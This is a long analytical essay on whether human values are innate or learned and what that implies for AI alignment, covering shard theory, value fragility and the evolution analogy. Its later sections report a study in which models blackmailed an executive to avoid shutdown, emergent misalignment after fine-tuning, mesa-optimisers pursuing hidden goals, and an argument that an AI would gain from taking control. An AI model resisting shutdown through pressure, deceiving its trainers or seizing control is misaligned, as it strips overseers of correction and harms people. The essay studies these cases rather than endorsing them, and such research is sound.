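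He gives his current explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). During the unpleasant sessions, a predictor learned that the stick meant salt. The injection changed how the Steering Subsystem responded to this prediction, but not the prediction itself. An innate circuit in effect contains the rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, so the prediction of salt produced a positive signal instead of disgust when the rat saw the stick.

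A believer in evolved mental modules could instead explain the result by supposing that rats are born with one module that understands diet and another that plans routes. Byrnes considered this and replied that he could not imagine how an innate module would take in something as arbitrary as the meaning of a stick. Miller would probably object that this is another argument from failure of imagination.

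A second experiment shows that rats do not always make such connections. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later they tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. The others behaved as if they did not know that sugar water would be especially welcome when they were thirsty.

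Byrnes thinks the main difference is timing. The stick came immediately before the salt, whereas a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. He distinguishes hundreds of small predictors for particular bodily reactions from one large predictor of how good a situation is overall. The small ones respond strongly to what is about to happen but fade within seconds or a few steps, while the large one can respond to distant prospects. But the large predictor has to learn from experience, and these rats had never experienced sugar water as a relief from thirst.

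An earlier observation by Balleine supports this explanation. Rats that learned to press the lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but did not go to the food once it was available. Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it.

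The salt rats may also have planned less than their behaviour suggests. In another experiment, published by Dickinson and a colleague in 1983, one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and for others it opened the plain-water door, while the remaining door opened by itself. After injections that made them feel short of salt, both groups pressed the disconnected lever equally often. Byrnes explains this by saying that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which gave them a general feeling of encouragement, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. An innate circuit of this kind can make an animal eager without determining what it does.

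Byrnes has other doubts about his account. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, so they might have generalised from experience after all. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified the difference between the two kinds of predictor, because some bodily reactions in people respond to distant prospects. For example, once Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, the idea of eating more would have made him feel sick. Byrnes does not consider experiments of this kind a very good way to learn about the brain, because several explanations usually fit each result.

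### From spiders to admiration

The Steering Subsystem can use taste to supply a correct answer, but no sense organ detects whether an admired colleague is disappointed. Byrnes had no satisfactory solution when he gave his EleutherAI talk. He has since proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint whose third version he posted in May 2026.

The solution starts with innate detectors for other people, which can respond to faces, voices, footsteps or touch by switching on a signal in the Steering Subsystem. A learned predictor then extends this signal to absent people, just as someone who has seen spiders can shudder when told that one is behind them. Because the detectors use several senses, someone born blind would still have voices and touch to train the predictor. Turner's argument from blindness is therefore much weaker against this proposal than against a circuit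 at a fixed position in the cortex.

The brain must also learn from the right moments. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, a simple predictor might attach fear to the singer. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and allowing the predictor to learn only while the person is attending to what they see. One of Turner's readers described a related view, in which people have no hard-coded fear of spiders and snakes, but such shapes draw extra sensory attention, which makes the fear easier to learn.

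Byrnes also uses attention and learning rate to explain how a brain detects another person's feelings. One predictor learns to recognise pleasure from the cortex's representation of a person's own bodily feelings, and it learns only while the person is attending to their own body. When the person notices someone else, Zoe, their attention leaves their own body for a fraction of a second, and the cortex's representation of feelings comes to match its representation of Zoe. If Zoe looks pleased, the predictor signals pleasure. Because the signal for another person is on at that moment, the Steering Subsystem can treat the pleasure as hers.

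A further circuit could turn this reading into a motive. In simplified form, the reward would be

$$r \propto a \times f \times q$$

where $q$ is how pleased or displeased Zoe seems, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is how important the encounter feels. A friend's happiness would then be rewarding and an enemy's happiness unpleasant. Byrnes therefore traces both compassion and spite to a single circuit.

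He thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It reacts most strongly when another person, such as Zoe, makes eye contact with someone or speaks to them directly. Zoe is usually thinking about them at such moments, so if she is pleased, it is often with something they have done. After enough of these moments, they come to want Zoe's approval in particular. The factor $a$ would explain why a compliment from an intimidating boss means more than the same words from a stranger.

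There is some evidence of such social motives in animals. Rats will free a trapped rat from a restraint, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a contented rat. He also doesn't know exactly where to find the signal that another person is present. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its connections.

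Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the momentary reading of other people's feelings, and much less sure about the particular social circuits. His proposal allows innate reactions to what other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they think or see. He lists the sense of fairness as a result of social instincts but does not work out a circuit for it. A person can object to an unfair rule when nobody present is upset, so any explanation of fairness would need several more steps of learning.

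### Sutskever's question

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He could easily see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, because genes can connect a smell sensor to the neurons that release dopamine. But he pointed out that people have no sensor for social standing, so a large part of the brain has to work out what is going on socially, and evolution made people care about the result. He was convinced that these social desires are innate, and thought they had evolved quite recently, but he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution produced them.

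Sutskever suggested that genes might make people care about whatever activates a certain location in the cortex, since most cortical regions are in roughly the same place in everyone. He immediately rejected the idea because he thought locations were not fixed enough. Some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and all the usual regions then develop in the half that remains. This is good evidence against a single fixed location, though genes might still wire up matching places in both halves.

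Byrnes is convinced that social desires are innate mostly because people have them so reliably, including people with severe mental and emotional problems. Reliability alone doesn't settle this, because shared drives and shared features of childhood can also produce the same desire in nearly everyone. Byrnes adds that children crave admiration from a very early age, even when it brings no practical benefit, and that adults do too. For example, he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

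Byrnes's hypothesis had been online since 2024, but Sutskever evidently did not know of it or did not find it satisfying. Patel's episode with Marblestone a month later was billed in its description as answering Sutskever's question, and in it Marblestone recommended Byrnes's theories.

### Refutation or missing detail

Whether these mechanisms refute Turner depends on what counts as hard-coding. None of the proposals has shown that genes can hard-code a circuit in his strict sense, such as one that fires only at thoughts of death. In Byrnes's account, genes build a predictor and the signal that trains it, and experience determines which thoughts activate the predictor. Turner had allowed for something like this from the beginning. Pope expected genes to have "indirect handles" on what people come to value, and said that he and Turner were asking how the genome produces the effects it evidently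 has.

Richard Ngo objected that people may disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. Another commenter tried to make the question more precise. Any trait of a brain depends on both genome and environment, so the commenter asked whether it is easier to change the trait by changing the genome or by changing the environment. A third proposed looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about one abstract matter, such as seeking power. Such a gene would show that evolution can adjust a single learned motive, however indirectly, but nobody in the discussion could name one.

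Byrnes's mechanism explains how genes could have the indirect influence that Turner and Pope allowed for, but it also weakens Turner's conclusion that the innate machinery behind human values must be relatively simple. If the same few tools can produce compassion, spite and a wish for approval, evolution could have built many circuits from them and adjusted each separately. The evolved-values premise would then be partly right about social motives. Genes could make nearly everyone want the approval of people who seem important to them, but upbringing would determine whether those people are monks, surgeons or gang leaders, and what a person has to do to impress them.

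## Whether learned values are less complex or less fragile

If upbringing determines what an innate wish for approval leads to, knowing how little the genes specify isn't enough to infer how complex an adult's values are or how much would be lost if a powerful AI got them slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's argument was about adult values, so it could still hold even if people learn most of them.

### The recipe and the result

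Let $R$ be a person's innate drives, $E$ everything that has happened to them (including accidents of brain growth), and $L$ the process by which the brain learns from both. The person's adult values $V$ are then

$$V = L(R, E)$$

A computer program could print $V$ by storing descriptions of $L$, $R$ and $E$ and running $L$ on the other two. There may be a shorter program, but the shortest one can't be longer than this, so

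$$K(V) \le K(L) + K(R) + K(E) + \text{overhead}$$

where the overhead covers the instructions for joining the parts together.

Genes have to specify $L$ and $R$, so those two terms together can take up no more than about 775 megabytes, not counting the cell machinery that reads the genes. The genome doesn't limit $E$. Suppose a child hears 10,000 words a day until the age of 20, or 73 million words in total. At ten bits a word, a compressed transcript would fill about 91 megabytes, which is more than the 83 megabytes of DNA that selection seems to preserve. Everything the child saw, smelled and felt would add to that. Learned values can therefore be far more complex than values fully hard-coded by genes, so a small genome doesn't imply that adults have simple values.

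But the inequality only gives a maximum. People forget most of what they hear, and much of what they remember makes no difference to what they care about. Different upbringings may also lead to the same values, in which case the program can use whichever is easiest to describe:

$$K(V) \le K(L) + K(R) + \min_{E'\,:\,L(R,E')=V} K(E') + \text{overhead}$$

Values that develop in any normal childhood therefore can't be much more complex than the genome and the simplest normal childhood combined. This limit may apply to wanting company or resenting cheats, although even the simplest normal childhood includes other people, whose values are part of $E$. It doesn't apply to Byrnes's affection for his neighbour Dani, or to most of the 5,000 other things he likes, because each depends on something particular that happened to him.

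There is also a more encouraging way to use the formula. Let $K(V \mid E)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $V$ when somebody supplies $E$ for free. Then

$$K(V \mid E) \le K(L) + K(R) + \text{overhead}$$

AI developers are in roughly this position, since text, pictures and video record a large part of human experience. If developers could copy $L$ and $R$, an AI might come to love Bach by listening to him, without anyone having to write that into its goals.

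### Pope's hopeful answer

Pope expressed a hope of this kind on LessWrong in early 2022, before he and Turner published their essay on shard theory that September. He was replying to a question about how readers had most changed their minds in the past year, and said he had become a lot more optimistic about aligning AI within the previous two weeks.

AI researchers call it an inner alignment failure when a system trained by one criterion ends up pursuing something else. Pope thinks human values came from two such failures. Evolution selected people for fitness, which they don't pursue. Their reward circuits then trained them, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to stimulate those circuits directly. Since only humans have human values, Pope argued, this kind of failure is the only process known to have produced them. Other writers usually cite these failures as a warning, but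 Pope wanted researchers to ask how to bring about one that would lead to values humans could live with.

Pope's main example was the wish for a varied future. Most people would be unhappy if an AI replaced human minds and bodies with machinery that did the valuable kinds of thinking more efficiently. Pope suggested that this wish arises naturally from the way brains learn, whereas the usual explanation is that evolution gave people complicated and unusual values. A person has circuits for thinking about dogs only because there are dogs to think about. These circuits influence the person's decisions, and circuits whose influence leads to their own further use tend to survive. The person will therefore object to a future without dogs, even if it contains something "more optimal" in their place. Pope thought the same process explains why people come to value new things as they spend time with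 them, which few agents with a fixed goal would do.

This explanation predicts values that people don't have. A radiologist has elaborate circuits for recognising tumours but would be delighted by a world without cancer. Pope did say that a person's other values can override a single circuit, but the survival of circuits does not explain why those values override the circuit for tumours and not the one for dogs.

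Pope concluded that evolution supplied "a pretty simple value-learning and weighing mechanism" whose essential parts might not be hard to copy in an AI. In terms of the formula, he was betting that $L$ and $R$ are short enough to discover and that the values they produce do not depend too much on the details.

### Whether a second attempt would land in the same place

Joe Collman, in a reply to Pope, doubted that a process that had produced human values once would produce them again. He argued that evolution had not been directed at those values and just happened to produce them. If a gun has fired one bullet, he wrote, it can probably fire another, but he wouldn't expect the second to hit the first. He also thought people's good opinion of their own values was partly circular, because they tend to call whatever is working "good".

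Turner answered that Pope's argument could refer to either evolution or learning within a lifetime. He agreed that most runs of evolution would not produce human values, but he and Pope were not proposing to evolve AIs and hope they ended up with those values. They wanted to work out how one brain turns rewards into values and reproduce the parts of that process that matter. This is a fair answer to the comparison with a gun, because evolution produced humans once, while the learning process has run in every person alive, some seven billion examples by the count Pope has given elsewhere.

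However, all seven billion people had human brains and drives, and nearly all grew up among humans. Collman asked how anyone would know which features of the process a developer could safely leave out. He also noted that a process that makes humans care about humans might make AIs care about AIs. Humans might then, if very lucky, live as the AIs' pets. Because people shape the surroundings they learn from, a small difference at the start could also grow.

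Collman's most serious worry was that similar conditions might produce several sets of values that look alike in everyday behaviour, even though a future that maximised one would be nearly worthless according to another. He considered running a simple simulation of evolution twice and asking how much the inhabitants of the first world would approve of the second. He could not see how to make this test work, or what its failure would mean.

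He also disputed Pope's point about variety. He argued that simple goals that people can easily write down often lead to monotonous futures, but that most complicated goals would lead to complicated worlds, most of which would still be worthless to us. In his view, some variety is easy to get, but not the kinds that humans appreciate. The digits of π, for example, never settle into a repeating pattern, but people don't want a universe full of them. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, an older LessWrong essay, had warned that simple values do not necessarily lead to simple outcomes.

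In another discussion, Pope argued that a broad mixture of values is safer than a narrow one because it is less likely to omit something important. He suspected that values seem fragile partly because people try to list them. Different situations activate different values, and nobody can think of more than a few at once, so any list is a small sample that will always seem to have left something out.

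Pope's critic replied that a broad mixture of values may also include things we don't want. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever an AI makes them happy. The AI might learn to value smiles, button presses, dopamine in the person's brain and many other things. It might then devote some of the future to things the person would like, and much of the rest to copies of that person, drugged, grinning and wired to press the button ten times a second. Pope's point about lists is a good reason to distrust the feeling that values are fragile, but it doesn't answer this objection, which is about the unwanted things the AI might value as well.

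### Spiders, small furry animals and spite

Turner told Collman the process is probably not very fragile. He had always felt there was something wrong with the picture of human values as one extremely complicated formula that an AI must get exactly right. On Pope's theory, the apparent complexity comes from bargains among many fairly simple circuits that promote different things, and the outcome should still be acceptable if some circuits were a little stronger or weaker.

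Turner asked Collman to imagine a version of himself who had grown up with his innate rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. Turner thought the two Collmans would mostly get along. They could agree to have rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another, and neither would want to fill all of it with a favourite animal.

The example involves two kinds of fragility. The process is fragile if a small change in $R$ or $E$ leads to a large change in $V$. The values themselves are fragile if a future shaped by slightly different values would be nearly worthless by the original ones. To put the second more exactly, let $W_V(V')$ be the worth, judged by $V$, of a future that an agent with values $V'$ would create. Then $V$ is fragile if

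$$W_V(V') \ll W_V(V) \quad \text{for some } V' \text{ close to } V$$

How much a trait depends on upbringing doesn't determine how much would be lost if the trait were different. Language depends heavily on upbringing, so a child who grows up in Lyon instead of Leeds will speak French, but an English speaker would lose little if French speakers planned the future. Boredom may be the reverse. Almost everybody develops it, whatever their upbringing, but a powerful mind without it might replay one perfect experience for ever.

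In Turner's example, a small change in $R$ causes a modest, harmless change in $V$. A better explanation for the harmlessness than the galactic bargain is that the spider-lover would share nearly all our other values. The bargain assumes that both people have some power. If the spider-lover ruled alone, nobody could bargain on behalf of the rabbits, but the future would probably still be good because of those shared values.

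Other changes to the drives look much more dangerous. In Byrnes's sketch of the social instincts, adding a single minus sign would reverse the factor that separates friends from enemies. Someone with this change would enjoy their friends' misery, and a lifetime of normal experience would only teach them more about how to cause it. Measured by description length, this change is as small as Turner's swap. Collman is therefore right to ask which parts matter, and a general claim that the process is robust or fragile does not answer that question.

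Byrnes is less hopeful than Pope, though they have similar views of the brain and both think that a fairly short recipe produces human values. Byrnes emphasises that the innate drives have to be right and that nobody knows how to write the important ones. If he is right about sociopaths, an AI with no social drives could learn what people value without caring about it, however much human experience its developers supplied.

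Even a perfect copy of the drives might not reproduce human values. Collman observed that evolution selected reward signals for the behaviour they produced in actual brains, not for what would happen if someone maximised them. The human $R$ is therefore adapted to the human $L$. The same rewards could lead to different values in a system that learns differently, or in the same system in different surroundings. Turner himself said in the thread that a circuit that rewards sugar would teach people to like lollipops, chocolate or an electrode on the taste buds, depending on which had triggered it.

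### How small a difference would ruin a future

Yudkowsky's three examples of fragility remove boredom, contact with reality or conscious experience. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes in *An even deeper atheism* that these are very specific ways for values to be slightly different, a point he credits to Katja Grace. Yudkowsky sometimes suggests something much broader. He expects that if we began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. His examples don't establish this, since each removes something that most people consider essential.

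Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found. Let $U$ measure how good a possible future really is, and let $U'$ be an AI's slightly wrong version of that measure. The two may correlate closely among the options people ordinarily face, but a very powerful AI searches a much larger set, where the correlation may break down. If it does, knowing that a future has the highest possible $U'$ gives us no information about its $U$, and we should expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

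The breakdown has to come from somewhere, however, because searching harder does not cause it automatically. Suppose that $U$ and $U'$ both follow a bell curve across all options, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their joint distribution is normal with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid U' = t] = \rho\, t$$

If $\rho = 0.9$, an AI that picks the best of a million random options by $U'$ will typically find one that scores about 4.9 on $U'$ and 4.4 on $U$, which is about a tenth less than a perfect AI would have achieved. A wider search would raise the true value further. Defenders of the fragility argument therefore need a reason to think that extreme options follow a different pattern from ordinary ones. Boredom provides one. Nobody in ordinary life can choose to repeat a perfect hour for ever, so two people could agree about every choice they had ever faced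 and still disagree about that one. Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the connection fails.

Carlsmith then applies the argument to people, which makes its strongest form hard to accept. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and, with unlimited power, might prefer an empty universe. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for many stops and then go to opposite ends of the region. Carlsmith adds that if every small difference in values is fatal, people couldn't even trust their own future selves,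 who might have read a book or fallen in love.

Carlsmith does not believe any of this, and thinks very many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But his point is more pressing if people learn their values, because two people with nearly the same $L$ and similar drives still have very different experiences, so their values are bound to differ in thousands of details. Anyone who thinks a future run by decent strangers would be good has to accept that human values can vary a lot in this way and still produce a good future. But those strangers may all share the few things on Yudkowsky's short list, such as sympathy and boredom, without which the future would be worthless.

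In a later essay, Carlsmith separates two claims, much like the two kinds of fragility above. The first is that people who start with slightly different wants will end up with different values after careful reflection. He guesses that this is often false, at least for small variations on one person. The second is that slightly different values lead to very different futures when agents pursue them to the extreme. This also has exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied in a world built by an agent that wants as many as possible. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be comparatively content with a universe of rocks. And if one agent cares even a little about how things go by the other's standards, and needs only modest resources for its own aims, both may do well.

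How powerfully an agent pursues its values also matters. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what these mean. In familiar situations it might act almost exactly as its designers would wish, and the difference would show only in extreme choices. Fragility therefore depends on which two sets of values are compared and how powerfully the agent pursues them, so it is very difficult to infer from a single number for complexity.

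Carlsmith adds that if an AI's values and ours are fragile with respect to each other, the AI would have as little reason to like a future run by humans as we would have to like one run by the AI. It would then have more to gain by taking control, even if the attempt was risky.

### What people would keep on reflection

Wei Dai, who had found the flaw in Yudkowsky's simulation of natural selection, raised a different doubt in July 2011, more than a decade before shard theory. He accepted that people's apparent wants are complex, but argued that much of what people do is habit, which they might not endorse if they thought it over. He saw no reason, from evolutionary psychology or anywhere else, why a person's actual values must be complex if those are the values they would hold in reflective equilibrium, when further thought would change nothing.

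The evolutionary argument has a gap here, because selection may explain why people get bored without showing that they would want boredom to shape the future. When a reader called cousin_it asked whether Dai would discard boredom, Dai thought he might. He asked himself why he disliked the idea of everyone enjoying the same thing forever, and found mainly an aversion to things that are too easy. He suspected that this aversion came from a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that wish. He thought a person needed reasons to turn a feeling into a value, whereas cousin_it had asked for reasons to give one up.

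Cousin_it concluded that the result of reflection depends heavily on where it starts. He would begin by protecting his values against simplification, Dai would begin by doing the opposite, and they could end up with very different values. Another reader argued that a simple result would be a remarkable coincidence, because the brain contains an enormous amount of accidental detail. Expecting it all to reduce to a short summary, the reader said, is like expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner. Dai replied that some of the detail is plainly irrelevant, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, so a defender of complexity has to show that much of the rest is relevant.

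Another reply was that even theories that look simple require many decisions. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical happy minds count twice, whether a machine that stores a bigger number in a register feels more pleasure, whether to maximise total or average welfare, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Changing one answer can completely change which future is best. Dai noted that this would make every system of values complex, so it wouldn't show that human values are more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure. He allowed that it might show that programmers are unlikely to get the values right by writing them down, and that conclusion matters more for AI.

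If people learn their values, reflection is a later stage of that learning, and the values a person keeps will depend on their experience and the values they already have. Reflection may shorten the description of a person's values, as when someone decides that only happiness matters, or lengthen it, as when a reader of novels learns to care about kinds of loyalty they had never noticed. The learning view therefore does not settle Dai's question, but it makes it less likely that everyone would arrive at the same short description.

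Dai was interested in the question partly for practical reasons. If the right answer is simple, somebody might discover it within a few decades and write it directly into an AI. If not, a method that infers values from people looks better. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would try to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on the wishes that converged.

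### Values as shared adaptations

Critics have long complained that nobody knows whether such an extrapolation would converge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which appeared in late 2025, defines human values as whatever evolutionary adaptations humans have about outcomes, and presents this definition as firmer. These values include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F (24°C), and also for truth, fairness and freedom within limits. Some serve the individual, such as the desire for all the money in a bank vault. Others make it possible to live in a society that will punish anyone who takes that money.

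On this definition, human values rank only some possible outcomes. They clearly settle whether an AI should kill everybody, but give little or no guidance on questions that our ancestors never faced. The definition doesn't settle disagreements caused by upbringing, unless the disagreement itself follows an evolved pattern. For example, people who grow up in a dangerous society might be adapted to give more weight to social cohesion. Many different AI goals would be compatible with such a partial ranking. As the essay acknowledges, evolutionary psychology is far from able to supply the details, and many of its current explanations are only plausible stories. The essay is meant to tell future AIs what to look for.

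The essay's author defended it in a comment by saying that human values are complex and fragile but that "one description of them fits in a ~4GB genome". The genome holds less than a gigabyte, but the more important mistake is treating it as a description of human values. In the formula, genes specify $L$ and $R$, but an adult's values also depend on $E$. The genome would come close to describing our values if selection built most of their content directly, but if people learn most of it, the definition leaves out much of what they care about. For instance, no adaptation favours Welsh over any other language, so an AI that respected only shared adaptations could let Welsh die out without violating its instructions, unless it also gave weight to what living people want.

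A commenter also objected that shared adaptations include tribalism and a taste for dominance, which would be bad to copy into a powerful machine. The author replied that intelligent people can see that the whole species is now the sensible tribe. This reply relies on reflection, as does the essay's treatment of harmful evolved tastes such as the love of sugar, where it uses something close to coherent extrapolated volition. The definition therefore depends more on that proposal than it first appears to.

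By contrast, Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, identifies values with the mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its running estimate of how good things are. He draws on research into emotion, reinforcement learning and moral psychology. An adult's fondness for Welsh would count as a value under this definition, wherever it came from. The definition treats values as outputs of learning rather than inputs, so it doesn't exclude learned values in advance. But it also makes the target as complex as whatever people have learned to want.

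### What AI systems have picked up from people

Large language models offer a partial test of the hope that human experience will produce human values. Developers train them on an enormous record of what people have said and done, so much of $E$ is present, but their learning process and rewards are not human. Pope argued in the early exchanges that such models already displayed social instincts more skilfully than many people. His critic replied that the models produced social behaviour in text, but that the processes behind it might be very different from those in people. Image generators, for example, make beautiful pictures without, as far as anyone can tell, the pride that human illustrators take in their work.

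Later experiments support the critic's distinction between knowing about a value and acting on it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Models often wrote in their reasoning that their own blackmail would be unethical, and then went ahead. This resembles Byrnes's sociopath, although the scenario left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

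*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests that such behaviour might come from imitating humans. A model trained only to predict human text can imitate many characters, who want to survive because humans do, and later training may not remove this completely. If so, the models had absorbed a human value that people would not want a machine to have. An AI that learned from humans could therefore fail by being too much like us, as well as by being too different.

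Small changes in training examples can also have broad effects on a model's conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity. Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same kind of code for a computer security class. The apparent purpose of the code had therefore affected the model's conduct far outside programming, while its knowledge of human values presumably stayed much the same.

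The sensitivity can also be useful. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AIs behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned choices on their tests from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers trained the models to be helpful assistants.

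## Whether evolution is a fair comparison for training an AI

Experiments like these show directly how training changes a model's conduct. Before anyone could run them, writers on AI risk had to rely on comparisons, and they often chose human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, yet it produced people who use contraception and rarely think about their genes. Yudkowsky and others conclude that developers shouldn't expect an AI to care about the criterion they train it on. This argument doesn't depend on human values being complex. People who think values are learned object that selection trained them only indirectly, by building a learning process and a set of rewards that then trained each person's values.

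### The fitness example

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. They call a training process a base optimiser, because it searches among possible networks for one that scores well on a base objective. The resulting network may itself search among plans for the ones that best serve an objective of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi$ for its behaviour,

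$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training selects a network's weights by the behaviour they produce, without measuring the objective the network uses to choose that behaviour. It therefore cannot distinguish two networks that have different objectives but behave alike during training. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it enters a maze with a blue door.

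In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser, the human brain is the mesa-optimiser, and a decision not to have children is a possible example of the mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues offered this only as an illustration and did not expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny".

Yudkowsky gave the example much more weight in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He wrote that training on an exact criterion does not create a mind that pursues it, and that this "is what happened in the only case we know about". He also argued that a mind's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its goals do. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which help to correct them, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that worked well in training and leads to bad results elsewhere. In his account, people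 still served fitness after they took up farming, and stopped only when contraception and much other technology arrived in a rapid burst. He expects an AI's good behaviour to fail similarly late and suddenly.

### Pope's five reasons

In August 2022 Pope argued that this comparison tells us very little about AI. His argument can use the earlier formula $V = L(R, E)$, in which a person's values result from their learning process, innate rewards and experience. If $S$ is the history of natural selection, which influenced people's values only by way of the other factors, then

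$$P(V \mid L, R, E, S) = P(V \mid L, R, E)$$

Someone who knew a person's learning process, rewards and experience would therefore learn nothing more about that person's values by studying evolution. In practice nobody can write down $L$ or $R$, so evolutionary history may still offer clues to both. But Pope was mainly interested in how training leads to values, and he gave five reasons to study this in human lifetimes rather than in evolution.

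One objection to the comparison is that training an AI resembles a lifetime's learning more than it resembles evolution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights a network computes with. Learning likewise changes the brain circuits a person thinks with, whereas natural selection changes only genes. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a modern network, and experience with AI suggests that the number of adjustable parts strongly affects how a system learns.

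Three more reasons concern the available evidence. Billions of people have learned values, whereas humans evolved only once. Those people also differ in their rewards, brains and surroundings, so they cover a wider range of learning processes, although Pope accepts that this range is still tiny compared with all possible minds. Finally, researchers can observe and experiment on people today, but they mostly have to guess at the selection pressures on early humans.

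Pope's last reason is that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so no one could have valued it more than anyone else did, and selection can only act on such differences. Turner made the same point in terms of shard theory, arguing that rewards cannot strengthen thoughts about fitness if people never have them.

Hubinger and colleagues had already described much of this obstacle. Early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA exists or how their actions affected their fitness. To pursue fitness, they would have needed an innate model of DNA and of everything that helps it spread, and such a model would need a very long description. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to what people sense. A child who cared only about fitness would also have to work out that stubbing a toe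 might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

But Hubinger and colleagues treated part of this as a warning about AI. In a complicated environment, a system saves a lot of computation if training gives it convenient substitutes for the real objective, so they expected artificial systems to face the same pressure. Pope was more hopeful, arguing that people usually come to value things they can easily form concepts of, and that an AI could learn the concepts its developers want it to value.

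Evidence from language models supports him on the concepts. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay defending a more hopeful view of training, observes that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness. It also acknowledges that a model may understand human welfare without being motivated by it. Some concepts are much harder to define than others. One reader told Pope that many people value doing what is right, a concept even philosophers find mysterious, and asked how an AI would learn to value the correct version of it.

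Pope estimated that about 60 per cent of the evidence on how training relates to values should come from human learning, 4 per cent from evolution and 36 per cent from everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and experiments on AI. He said he had not thought about these weights very deeply. In a later note, having learned more about how deep networks generalise, he moved them "quite a lot towards" current results in machine learning, which reduces the weight on both human learning and evolution.

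### Engineers in place of evolution

Byrnes had objected to the comparison a year earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), because he did not think people would build a human-level AI the way evolution built the brain. He divides the analogy into three parts. First, an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process does most of the real design and leaves people puzzled about how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for their descendants to evolve. Byrnes expected at most two of these to hold.

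He argues from the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of random machines. Engineers have likewise written the major learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that need little computing power to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they may need weeks on a supercomputer but work by fairly simple principles.

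Byrnes therefore prefers to compare the genome to the code engineers write to train an AI. In this comparison, natural selection corresponds to the engineers, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult to the trained system.

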